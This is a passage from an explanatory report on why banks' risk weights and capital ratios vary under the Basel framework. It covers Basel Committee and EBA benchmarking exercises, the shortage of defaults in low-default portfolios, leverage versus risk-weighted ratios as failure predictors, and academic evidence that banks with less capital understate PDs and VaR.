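LGD may have mattered more in these tests than it does across banks' whole loan books. Most of the borrowers were high-quality, which left less room for PDs to differ. The Basel Committee's separate analysis of reported data found that PD mattered more than LGD for company loans.

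The banks' own estimates did not always lower their requirements. Compared with the standardised approach, the estimates gave lower average risk weights for loans to banks and companies at nearly every participant, but higher ones for loans to governments at 20 banks.

### From risk weights to capital ratios

The Basel Committee estimated how much these differences could change a bank's capital ratio. It calculated how far each bank's risk weights were, on average, above or below the median for each class of borrower. It then assumed that the same deviation applied to all the bank's loans in that class, and recalculated the bank's RWA with median risk weights. To get the new capital ratio, it assumed that each bank had reported a ratio of 10% and divided the same capital by the new RWA.

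An invented bank has capital of 10 and RWA of 100, of which wholesale loans make up 40. Its risk weights for these loans are 30% below the median, so its wholesale RWA would be 40 ÷ 0.7 = 57.1 if it used the median weights. The table shows the effect on its capital ratio. The last column assumes that its risk weights for all other lending are also 30% below the median.

| | Bank's own risk weights | Median weights for wholesale loans | Median weights for all loans |
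|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale loans | 40 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Other loans | 40 | 40 | 57.1 |
| Market and operational risk | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total RWA | 100 | 117.1 | 134.3 |
| Capital | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capital ratio | 10% | 8.5% | 7.4% |

If the bank's wholesale risk weights were instead 30% above the median, its ratio would rise to 11.0%. The ratio therefore falls by more than it rises for a deviation of the same size.

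In the real results, switching to median risk weights would move the banks' capital ratios from 10% to between 7.8% and 11.8%. Twenty-two of the 32 banks would stay within one percentage point of 10%. Two would fall further and eight would rise further, so most of the banks far from the median had been more cautious than their peers. The average change, up or down, would be 0.8 percentage points, or 8% of the ratio.

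Fairly small differences in judgement could produce changes of this size. The Basel Committee calculated that a bank's ratio would change by about 0.6 points if its PDs were off by half a rating grade and its LGDs were off by four percentage points. About half of the banks were within 0.6 points of the benchmark.

Banks regard the size of each loan as sensitive, so the Committee did not collect it and gave every borrower equal weight. When it simulated other loan sizes, the order of the banks stayed much the same, but some banks' deviations changed materially in size. The borrowers were also not typical, because the Committee had chosen ones to which many banks were exposed. They accounted for more than 40% of the average participant's exposure to governments but less than 10% of its exposure to companies.

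The main calculation applies the deviations only to wholesale loans, which made up about 40% of the participants' credit RWA. If the deviations hold for the entire banking book, including mortgages and other retail loans, the effect is roughly two and a half times as large for a typical bank.

The Basel Committee published that calculation but warned against relying on it. Banks with low risk weights for one class of wholesale borrower did not necessarily have low ones for the others, so there was little reason to expect the same pattern in mortgages. Banks also have longer default records for some other kinds of lending and need less judgement to estimate the risk of those loans.

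The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016), a follow-up with 35 banks, covered retail and small-business loans. It found that, averaged across banks, PDs matched actual default rates reasonably well, but loss estimates matched actual losses less well. Individual banks' estimates were much further from their outcomes, partly because local conditions differed. More data therefore helped, but doubts about individual banks remained.

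In *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee's press release for the first study, chairman Stefan Ingves said that supervisors and banks were already using the banks' relative positions in the results to improve consistency.

### The shortage of defaults

Banks call portfolios of governments, banks and large companies "low-default portfolios" because these borrowers rarely default. Suppose a bank lends to all 46 governments in the test for ten years and none defaults. The table shows how likely this is for different true PDs, if defaults are independent. It also shows the risk weight the Basel formula gives each PD, with an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years.

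| True PD of each government | Chance of no default in ten years | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 79% | 20% |
| 0.10% | 63% | 30% |
| 0.50% | 10% | 70% |

A decade without defaults is easily consistent with the first two PDs and does not rule out the third. Two banks that had no defaults over that decade could therefore defend capital requirements that differ by a factor of two or three.

The problem is worse for LGD because a bank can measure losses only on borrowers that default, whereas it can learn something about PD from those that do not. After ten years without a default, the bank in the example has no loss data of its own and must use outside data, losses on other kinds of loan, or expert judgement. Several of the outlier banks that the Basel Committee visited had applied data on medium-sized companies to large, highly rated ones.

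The lack of defaults partly explains why banks' LGD estimates differed most for governments. It also makes the median a weaker benchmark, because the middle estimate is as untested as any other.

Banks disagree about more ordinary companies too. *An analysis of the consistency of banks’ internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) used German credit-register data on 40 banks and 17,000 companies from 2008 to 2012, and found that PDs for the same company varied widely between banks. In the United States, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues compared the PDs that banks in the same syndicated loan gave the borrower. The median gap between the highest and lowest PD was 0.51 percentage points, or about 90% of the median PD.

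Not all of this disagreement affects a bank's total requirement. Only 5% of the variation in PDs that Berg and Koziol measured came from banks whose estimates were consistently higher or lower than others'. Most of the rest concerned particular borrowers, and such differences tend to cancel out in a large portfolio. This result is more reassuring than the Basel Committee's, but it covers only PDs. The Committee's calculation also included LGDs, which many banks had set at one level for almost all borrowers in a class.

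The distinction between scattered and consistent differences also helps in judging whether banks disagree honestly. *Some Evidence on the Consistency of Banks' Internal Credit Ratings* compares the ratings that US lenders gave to the same borrowers between 1994 and 1998. It accepts that reasonable people may differ about a borrower, but says that biased ratings or very frequent inconsistencies may be grounds for a bank to review its procedures.

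### Changes in the European Union

The EBA has tested EU banks on common borrowers several times. *Results from the 2017 Low Default Portfolios (LDP) Exercise* (2017) showed some convergence since the previous exercise in 2015. The range covering the middle half of banks' estimates fell from 23 to 15 percentage points for LGDs of governments, and from 0.13 to 0.07 points for PDs of banks and similar institutions.

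But the possible effect on requirements did not shrink. The EBA calculated that if banks with risk weights below the benchmark had used benchmark estimates instead, their risk weights would have risen by 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 in the 2015 exercise. Many more banks took part in 2017, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Among banks on the advanced version, low risk weights seemed to come mainly from low LGDs and high ones from high PDs. When a bank's PD pushed its risk weight above the benchmark, a low LGD often offset the effect.

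The EBA's *Results from the 2019 Low-Default and High-Default Portfolios Exercise* reported more favourable findings. Banks again ranked borrowers consistently. Differences in PD for the same borrower produced an interquartile range in risk weights of 8% for large companies and 4% for governments and institutions. The EBA took these results as support for the general reliability of the IRB approach. They are good evidence about PDs but leave out the effect of LGD, the larger source of variation in the Basel Committee's test. Serious understatement of risk by a few banks could also fall outside the interquartile range.

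The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), which has the latest results, compares each bank's average estimates for its own loans. The differences between banks therefore include real differences between their borrowers, so they are weaker evidence of differences in banks' practices than a test in which banks rate the same borrowers. The report's advantage is that it follows a fixed group of banks from 2015 to 2025.

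PDs have converged for companies, banks and similar institutions, and retail loans secured on property. For companies, the range covering nearly all the banks' average PDs narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points. The range for the middle half barely changed, so the narrowing came from outlying banks moving closer to the rest. The EBA suggests that work by regulators and supervisors may explain the convergence. LGDs show no clear trend, or at most a slight fall for some kinds of loan.

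The table gives the average LGDs at the end of 2024 for banks on the advanced version. A quarter of banks were at or below the lower figure, and a quarter at or above the upper one.

| Borrowers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 8% | 22% | 45% |
| Banks and similar institutions | 25% | 31% | 42% |
| Large companies | 27% | 33% | 40% |

Governments still show the widest range, as they did in 2013, although only 11 banks use the advanced version for them. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in risk, since the banks do not all lend to the same governments.

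The EBA tried to find out how much of the remaining variation reflects real risk. It divided banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years. Average PDs generally rose with default rates, as they should, but the groups overlapped heavily. The EBA concluded that the underlying risk did not seem to justify all of the spread. For LGD, the size of loans relative to their collateral explained only 15% of the variation for companies, and even less for loans secured on property.

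Banks also estimate PD and LGD in their accounts, to set provisions for loan losses. Accounting rules set no minimum values for these estimates and do not require the same margins of caution as the capital rules. For company loans under the advanced version, the standard deviation of banks' PDs was 40% of the mean in their capital calculations and 74% in their accounts. Part of the gap arises because accounting estimates follow current economic conditions more closely, but it also suggests that the limits in the capital rules already keep banks' estimates closer together than they would otherwise be.

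National supervisors reviewed the estimates that departed from the benchmarks. In several portfolios, they judged 10% to 13% of estimates to be unjustifiably low, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be unjustifiably high. This imbalance is consistent with banks' incentive to hold less capital. However, supervisors may also look harder for underestimates because EU law specifically requires them to correct these.

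The figures may still change as banks replace old models. In 2016, the EBA began a programme to make banks define default and estimate PD and LGD in more similar ways, and it planned for most changes to be in place by January 2022. In September 2025, some banks were still using models that did not fully comply, and supervisors did not expect the last corrections to some portfolios until 2026.

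## Differences in the risk weights that banks report

Tests on identical positions and borrowers isolate differences in method, but each covers only a small part of what a bank holds. The figures that banks report to their supervisors cover all of a bank's holdings, but those holdings differ between banks, as do the methods. Anyone using these figures therefore has to estimate how much of the variation comes from holdings and how much from methods.

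### The 2013 analysis of reported data

The Basel Committee published such an estimate in July 2013, in the same study as its test on common borrowers. The study used June 2012 data from 102 banks in 15 jurisdictions, and 57 of those banks were large and internationally active. Supervisors had collected the data on a common template, in more detail than banks typically published.

A bank's average credit risk weight is its credit RWA divided by its credit exposures. The Committee could also calculate this average under Basel I for 67 of the banks.

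| Average credit risk weights of 67 banks | Basel I | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 22% | 11% |
| Highest | 64% | 62% |
| Dispersion (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 0.24 | 0.34 |

With the same capital, a bank with an average risk weight of 11% could hold more than five times as many loans as one with an average of 62%. But banks' averages already varied a lot under Basel I. Its weights were fixed, so the variation came mainly from the mix of assets. A bank with many government bonds had a lower average than one with many company loans. Because Basel II also distinguishes between loans within each class, the Committee expected averages to vary more.

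Banks with high average risk weights under Basel I also tended to have high averages under Basel II. The correlation was 0.70, so a linear relationship with the Basel I averages accounts for 49% (0.70 squared) of the variance in the Basel II averages. The mix of assets may therefore explain about half of the variation under Basel II.

Credit risk accounted for 77% of the variation in banks' total RWA. Operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud and system failures) accounted for 9%, and leftover minimum requirements based on Basel I accounted for 3%. Within credit risk, company loans contributed 42% of the variation, retail loans 34%, and loans to governments only 10%. Banks' risk weights for government loans differed widely in relative terms but averaged just 3%, so even large relative differences added little to RWA.

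### How much of the variation reflects real risk

The Committee estimated the effect of asset mix by calculating what each bank's average risk weight would be if the bank applied the industry's average weight to each asset class. The table illustrates this with two invented banks and the study's average weights, using four asset classes instead of the Committee's nine.

| | Companies | Retail | Banks | Governments | Average at industry weights | Reported average |
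|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry risk weight | 48% | 28% | 18% | 3% | | |
| Bank C's exposures | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 36.5% | 40% |
| Bank D's exposures | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% | 23.5% | 18% |

The reported averages differ by 22 percentage points, and asset mix explains 13 of them. The other nine come from different risk weights within asset classes. Bank D may lend to safer companies than Bank C, or its models may produce lower weights for equally risky ones.

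Across the real banks, the calculated and reported averages had a correlation of more than 60%. The Basel Committee concluded that asset mix explained a major portion of the variation. However, the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 60% explains only 36%. A second calculation, based on standard deviations, put the contribution of asset mix at about half.

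The Committee's "tentative estimates" suggested that real risk and practice had "perhaps equal impact" on the variation within asset classes. If asset mix explains half of the total variation and real risk explains half of the rest, together they explain three quarters. This matches the study's finding that up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights came from differences in what banks held.

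The words "up to" mean that the share could be lower. If asset mix explains only 36% of the variation and real risk explains half of the remainder, together they explain 68%. If asset mix explains half but real risk explains only a quarter of the remainder, they explain about 63%. In its 2016 summary of the study, the Committee made the safer claim that asset mix explained more than half of the variation.

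Even the estimate for asset mix depends on banks' own models, because the industry weights are averages of what those models produce. If every bank underestimated the risk of lending to governments, a bank with many government bonds would have a low average at industry weights, and the calculation would count this as a real difference in risk. The method can't detect an error that all banks share, although it can detect a bank that departs from its peers.

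Comparing estimates with outcomes avoids part of this problem. Banks' PDs had a strong positive correlation with past default rates for both company and retail loans, although some banks were far from the overall pattern. LGDs had only a weak correlation with past losses for retail loans and no clear correlation for company loans. These comparisons are rough because the past data mostly began in late 2008 and countries record losses differently.

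Banks' average risk weights were only weakly related to other measures of their risk. Banks' rankings by average risk weight explained about 11% of the variation in how much their share prices moved and 5% of the variation in their credit ratings. A close match was unlikely, though, because investors and rating agencies also consider how much capital a bank has and whether its government might rescue it.

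The Committee could measure a few effects of practice directly. Banks on the IRB approach often keep some loans on the standardised approach, and this practice accounted for about 5% of the variation in total RWA. Risk weights also depended on which version of the IRB approach a bank used. For company loans, they averaged 45% at banks on the advanced version and 56% at banks on the foundation version, with average LGDs of 33% and 40% respectively. The difference in LGDs alone would reduce a risk weight of 56% to about 46%. The data can't show whether the advanced banks recovered more from defaulted borrowers.

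### Mortgages and small-business loans

The Basel Committee's 2016 study looked at lending to households and small businesses, where reported risk weights varied even more than for large companies. At the end of 2013, average mortgage risk weights at 29 banks ranged from 5% to 80%, with half of the banks between 14% and 31%. For credit cards and similar lending, the range was 11% to 82%.

For retail loans, the Committee compared the banks' estimates with the defaults and losses that followed. It decided against another test on common borrowers because few banks lend to households in the same places, and mortgage terms and repossession laws differ between countries.

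Suppose two banks report average mortgage risk weights of 20% and 60%. The Committee puts their actual defaults and losses into the Basel formula and gets 30% for both. The ratio of actual to estimated risk is then 1.5 for the first bank and 0.5 for the second, so the gap in reported weights comes from the banks' estimates rather than their borrowers. If the formula had given 20% and 60%, both ratios would be 1 and the gap would appear to reflect a real difference in risk.

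Across banks, actual defaults averaged between 86% and 97% of the estimates, depending on the type of loan. Individual banks ranged from below 50% to above 150%. Actual loss rates were much further below the estimates, averaging 47% of estimated loss given default (LGD) for mortgages. LGDs are estimated for a downturn, so they should exceed losses in ordinary years. Some banks' losses may also have looked low because their worst cases were still open. Cases close early when borrowers resume payment, but a bank may need four or five years to repossess and sell a property.

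The Committee also calculated how capital ratios would change if every bank had the same ratio of actual to estimated risk. If each bank started with a capital ratio of 10%, more than half would stay within one percentage point of it, while the most extreme would move by two to three points. This is similar to the result for loans to governments, banks and large companies, although the method was very different.

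Not all of the variation in this calculation comes from banks' practices, because actual outcomes are an imperfect measure of risk, especially over short periods. Banks supplied only four to eight years of data on average, depending on the region. A bank that correctly estimates its long-run default rate will still see defaults exceed that estimate in a recession. Ten banks had more mortgage defaults than they had estimated, and four of them had been through years of unusually high defaults.

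For this reason, the study doesn't separate the variation caused by real differences in risk from the variation caused by differences in practice. The Committee said its method and data did not allow it to do so definitively. It tried to control for risk with information such as the size of loans relative to home values, but this had no strong relationship with defaults or losses across countries.

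After the Committee controlled for country and year, most banks' ratios of actual to estimated risk did not differ significantly. The banks' practices may still have differed. Banks in the same country share a supervisor, whose expectations influence their models, so controlling for country removes some practice-based variation along with differences in local risk. With so few years of data, a real difference between banks could also fail to reach statistical significance.

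Mortgage risk weights were more similar within regions than between them, and differences in loss given default (LGD) seemed to cause much of the variation. Local repossession laws could justify some of this variation.

The Committee also interviewed 12 of the banks and found differences in method that would affect RWA even if their loans were identical. Some banks based PDs on recent defaults, while others used an average over an economic cycle. After several good years, a bank that relies on recent defaults will report lower risk than one that uses a long average, and in a recession it will report higher risk, even if neither bank changes whom it lends to. Banks also differed in the interest rate they used to discount later recoveries and in how they treated open cases.

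### Risk-weighted ratios as predictors of bank failure

Another test of risk weights is whether they help identify banks that later fail. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets without weighting them. The invented bank at the start, with capital of 15 and assets of 250, has a leverage ratio of 6% whichever risk weights it uses. If risk weights are informative, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets should predict failure better than the leverage ratio does.

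*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, compared how well leverage ratios and risk-weighted ratios predicted failure among about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. It counted 37 banks as failed because they went into resolution (an official process for winding up or restructuring a bank) or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. Their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. The leverage ratio also predicted failure better when both ratios were included in one regression, and it remained significant after controls for economic growth and credit.

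The speech attributes this to the difficulty of estimating complex models from limited data. A model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in a short history that do not last. In a simulation of share-price volatility, the correct model outperformed a much simpler one only when it had more than 400 years of daily data. The simulation used artificial prices, so the exact figure means little for bank lending.

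The result reversed for smaller banks. Among about 8,500 US banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio was a significant predictor of failure at the 1% level, while the leverage ratio was not significant even at 10%. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Risk may be easier to measure at small, simple banks. Or, because US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, they may have been encouraged to buy riskier assets, whose added risk the ratio does not measure. If the second explanation is right, the leverage ratio predicted failures among large banks partly because many of them did not have to meet a minimum.

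The risk-weighted ratio's poor performance in the test is only indirect evidence against the IRB approach, in which banks use their own credit models. The ratios are from before the crisis, and the Basel Committee dates the introduction of Basel II to 2008. Most credit risk weights in the test must therefore have come from Basel I's fixed classes, with internal models used mainly for trading risks. The result is evidence against the risk weights of that time, including the simple ones.

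Later work broadly supports the result for large banks. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, analysed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted large banks' failures better than the risk-weighted ratio, while both mattered for smaller banks. Aikman and colleagues found that simple indicators such as leverage often outperformed more complex ones among large banks in several countries. The speech used preliminary results from their paper, so the paper is not independent confirmation. The speech and both papers study the same crisis. Estrella and colleagues (2000), whom the speech cites in support, studied US failures from an earlier period. They found that the two ratios predicted failure equally well over periods shorter than two years, but that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer ones.

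Banks disputed the case for the leverage ratio. American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* cites a test by the Clearing House, a US bank association, as evidence of the leverage ratio's flaws. The test compared how well the two ratios predicted failures in the crisis. The article also criticizes US regulators for setting one leverage requirement at twice the Basel level, which constrained some banks. The association's members therefore had a direct interest in the test's result.

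Another response is that the two ratios serve different purposes. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain that the risk-weighted ratio requires more capital for riskier activities, while the leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size relative to its capital. Risky activities and excessive size relative to capital can each make a bank dangerous, so the ratio that predicts better in one crisis may not predict better in the next.

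Few large banks have failed since the crisis, so newer studies have to measure risk in other ways. The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) used four market-based measures of systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one bank spreads through the financial system. Higher risk-weighted ratios were associated with lower risk on all four measures, and higher leverage ratios with lower risk on three. But the leverage regressions had at most 230 observations, compared with more than 800 for the risk-weighted ratios, so the results cannot show which ratio is more informative.

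### Whether variation has fallen since 2013

The 2022 evaluation covers only reforms that countries had put in place by 2019. It therefore leaves out the reforms most directly aimed at the variation between banks, the output floor and the revised rules for measuring RWA, which most countries had not yet adopted.

The evaluation shows that large banks' average credit risk weight fell between 2014 and 2021. The Basel Committee suggests that good economic conditions may have lowered estimates of risk, and that banks held more government debt and government-guaranteed loans, which have low weights. However, according to the National Law Review's *The UK’s PRA Publishes Consultation on Basel 3.1*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority was concerned that average weights had fallen over ten years because banks' models widely underestimated risk.

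Neither explanation shows whether banks' weights have become more alike. If two banks' average weights fall from 40% and 20% to 30% and 15%, the overall average falls by a quarter, but one bank's weight is still twice the other's. In a consultation reproduced in Better Regulation's *Background and overview of proposals* (2022), the UK regulator still argued that variability in RWA makes banks' capital ratios less consistent and comparable.

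In the Basel Committee's figures, banks' average risk weights for company loans varied less at the end of 2013 than in June 2012, but the change may only reflect which banks the Committee included. The middle half of banks had averages between 44% and 64% in June 2012, when the figures covered 88 banks, and between 39% and 54% at the end of 2013, when they covered only 30.

The European Banking Authority's series for a fixed group of EU banks provides better evidence. The banks' estimates of the probability of default, one of the two main inputs to the risk-weight formula, converged for several kinds of loan, although this may be partly because their borrowers became more alike. Their estimates of loss given default, the other main input, showed no clear trend.

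## Statistical studies of whether banks understate risk

A bank's low risk estimates may be honest, or they may serve its interest in holding less capital. Comparing banks' estimates for the same borrowers, or their reported figures, does not show which. Economists have therefore examined whether estimates are lower where banks gain more from low ones.

Suppose two banks lend to the same company, one with plenty of capital and the other close to its minimum. The company's chance of default is the same for both, but reporting a lower probability of default (PD) helps the second bank more, because it might otherwise have to issue shares or cut its lending. If banks close to the minimum report lower PDs than other banks do across thousands of shared borrowers, something connected with their capital is probably influencing the estimates.

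### Banks that lend to the same borrower

The closest test of this idea compares different banks' estimates of the same borrower's probability of default (PD) at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses data that US regulators collect on large syndicated loans. Since 2009, banks adopting Basel II have had to report their own risk estimates for these loans every quarter. The study covers 15 banks and nearly 15,000 loans to about 7,600 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

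Plosser and Santos measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD of the banks reporting on the same loan. If three banks rate a company at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.4% in the same quarter, their deviations are −0.2, 0 and +0.4 percentage points. Because the banks are rating the same borrower at the same time, neither the borrower's quality nor the state of the economy can explain the deviations. They focused on PD because it should depend only on the borrower, whereas a bank's loss given default (LGD) may be low because the bank is good at recovering money.

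Some banks consistently reported low or high PDs. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. When a bank's Tier 1 ratio, which counts only its core capital, was one percentage point lower, its PDs were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, or about a tenth of the sample's median PD of 0.7%. LGDs were not significantly related to capital.

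Across whole portfolios, the gap in PD between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. Plosser and Santos calculate that a gap of this size could change the RWA of a typical loan by 33%. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. With an LGD of 35% and a maturity of three years, the Basel formula lowers RWA by about a third if the PD drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, but by only about 13% if the PD drops from 2.5%, the sample average, to 1.5%.

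Low PDs are unlikely to have caused the low capital ratios, because lower PDs reduce RWA and so raise the ratio. A more plausible alternative explanation is that some banks are bolder than others, and a bold bank might both choose to hold little capital and sincerely believe that its borrowers are safe. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank with itself over time. A bank's PDs were lower, relative to other lenders', in quarters when its capital ratio was lower. A lasting attitude to risk can't explain this, although a change in attitude could.

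Banks with little capital could also report lower PDs than other lenders without any bias, if they join only the loans they consider safe. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked at the banks that arrange syndicated loans, which have other reasons to take part, such as fees and their relationship with the borrower. Among these banks, the relation between capital and PD in the first quarter of a loan was stronger than in the full sample.

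The relation was also stronger for larger loans, where a low PD saves more capital, and for privately held companies. There is less public information about private companies, so banks have more freedom in rating them and supervisors have less evidence for challenging the ratings.

Plosser and Santos also tested how well each bank's PDs explain the interest rates it charges. If a bank leaves information out of its PDs but uses it to set interest rates, the PDs should explain those rates poorly. The study found this pattern at banks with less capital, but only eight banks had arranged enough loans for the calculation, so the result is suggestive at best.

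The study compares banks' PDs with those of other banks, not with actual defaults, so its results would look the same if well-capitalised banks were too cautious and the others were right. Some of the banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. Plosser and Santos argue that these banks still had a reason to develop models that would give favourable results later. In 2014 they accepted that differences in attitude to risk might explain part of their findings. In the abstract of the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), they are firmer, concluding that the results suggest banks underreport risk.

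### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 made it possible to compare loans within the same bank. Banks that chose the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach moved their loans onto it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, these banks therefore had some company loans under the IRB approach and others under the standardised approach. They reported probabilities of default (PDs) for both groups, but only the PDs for IRB loans affected their capital requirements.

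In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million to study 45 such banks. The table shows their results for 2008 to 2012. To make the risk weights comparable, they also applied the IRB formula to the banks' PDs for standardised loans.

| | IRB loans | Standardised loans at the same banks |
|---|---|---|
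| Average PD | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the IRB formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average loss rate | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The IRB loans had lower PDs but defaulted more often. The 2008–09 recession alone does not explain this, because the same banks' PDs for standardised loans matched or slightly exceeded actual default rates over the same years. PDs for IRB loans were still too low in 2012, after the economy had recovered.

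The two groups contain different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that had borrowed from two of these banks when only one had moved its loan to the IRB approach. PDs for the same firm in the same year were 22% to 29% lower on IRB loans. Correcting an error of this size would raise the capital requirement for a loan with the median PD of 0.38% by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The banks also charged the same firm a higher interest rate on IRB loans. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew about the risk. But the register does not record interest rates, so the researchers had to infer them, for a much smaller sample, from repayment patterns and firms' accounts.

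The main rival explanation is that banks first moved the portfolios whose models happened to be most optimistic, which would give IRB loans low PDs even if no bank changed an estimate to save capital. Behn and colleagues respond that supervisors approved the better models first, and that the approved models were better at predicting which borrowers would default. They also regard moving optimistic models early as another way of exploiting the rules, but it would still be different from biasing an estimate.

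Another test avoids the problem by using only IRB loans. When two banks had both moved their loans to the same firm to the IRB approach, the bank with less capital reported a lower PD for the firm. Plosser and Santos found the same relation in the US data. Among the German banks, the understatement was clearest at those with capital ratios below about 10% and disappeared at those above about 17%.

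Behn and colleagues also estimated the total effect on capital. They divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD and replaced the PDs with actual default rates.

| Reported PD | Actual default rate ÷ average reported PD | Capital per 100 of unsecured lending, from reported PDs | Capital per 100, from actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
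| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Requirements for the unsecured part of these loans would rise by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About €24 billion of the increase comes from the group with the lowest PDs.

This calculation probably overstates how much the banks' incentives mattered, because sorting loans by reported PD makes the lowest group look understated even when errors are random. Suppose 1,000 firms all have a true PD of 0.2%, and an unbiased bank rates half of them at 0.1% and half at 0.3% by chance. The firms rated 0.1% will default twice as often as their rating implies, although the bank's average PD is exactly right. But if all the errors were random, the highest group should default less often than its PDs imply, and in the German data it defaulted 1.2 times as often as they implied. Some of the understatement is therefore real. The comparison of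 loans to the same firm gives a smaller but more reliable estimate of the effect.

When an existing loan moved to the IRB approach, its PD did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have rewritten old ratings. But in 2009, the PDs of loans made in the 12 months after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than the PDs of loans made in the 12 months before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform gave banks less reason to record unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a firm's managers. By leaving out such information, a bank could report less risk without changing the model its supervisor had approved.

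The German and US studies have different results on which loans' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the largest understatement for the safest borrowers, and explain that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found that the bias increased with a bank's shortage of capital, and increased more for riskier borrowers. They explain that a bank must cut a high PD further to save the same amount. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because the German study compares PDs proportionally and the US study compares them in percentage points. If a bank cut every PD by a fifth, the gaps in percentage points would be larger for riskier borrowers. But if the incentive to save capital can explain either pattern, finding one of them is not much evidence that banks act on that incentive.

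### Trading losses that exceeded VaR

Risk estimates for trading portfolios can be tested against outcomes within weeks. Losses should exceed a bank's value-at-risk (VaR) at 99% confidence on about one trading day in 100, or 0.63 days in a quarter of 63 trading days. Supervisors call each such day an exception. A reckless bank should expect as many exceptions as a cautious one, because it should report a higher VaR.

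Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected exceptions at some of the largest US, European and Canadian institutions from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter.

| Period | Average exceptions per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected if VaR is accurate | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
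| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, banks had slightly fewer exceptions than expected, so the averages do not show a general understatement. In calm years, VaR was too high. Begley and colleagues looked at which banks had exceptions and when, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. They found that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

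If daily trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank could increase its exceptions from 0.54 to 1.71 by lowering its VaR by only about a fifth. Extreme losses are more common in real trading than in a normal distribution, so the necessary reduction would be larger.

Bad models are the obvious alternative explanation. A bank that was unprepared for the financial crisis might have lost capital and kept underestimating market movements without intending to mislead its supervisor. Begley and colleagues consider it unlikely that large banks would be surprised repeatedly, since they update their models often. But this argument depends on how quickly banks learn, and most of the exceptions occurred during the crisis years.

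They therefore used a threshold in the rules. Supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the past year. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, where the multiplier is 3. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where it faces closer scrutiny and a higher multiplier. At ten, the multiplier reaches its maximum of 4. A bank has a stronger reason to avoid its fifth exception than its sixth, because the fifth brings much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

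A bank with five exceptions is unlikely to have a model five times worse than that of a bank with four, though its model may well be somewhat worse, or it may hold positions in more turbulent markets. The result therefore favours the incentive explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

Begley and colleagues also found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank had less equity. This suggests that banks used their freedom to choose volatility assumptions to report less risk. Penalties may do little to prevent this because they come later. In formal models of misreporting, a bank weighs the benefit of reporting a low figure against the expected penalty, and a bank that urgently needs capital may accept the risk of a higher requirement next year.

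Sizova, using a larger hand-collected data set than Begley and colleagues had, also reports evidence of underreporting, which supports the link between capital and VaR. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examine banks' methods directly. They find that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, holding period and length of data history, and that banks with low equity chose less conservative methods. The length of the data history was also one of the main influences on VaR in the Basel Committee's trading tests, and these findings add a possible motive for banks' choices. Even so, each of these methods can comply fully with the rules.

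### Risk weights after model approval

If banks use their models to save capital, average risk weights (RWA as a share of total assets) should fall when supervisors approve the models. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014) tested this in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, using 115 banks from 21 OECD countries. They found that average risk weights fell after a bank received approval to use the IRB approach, even after accounting for changes in the kinds of assets the banks held.

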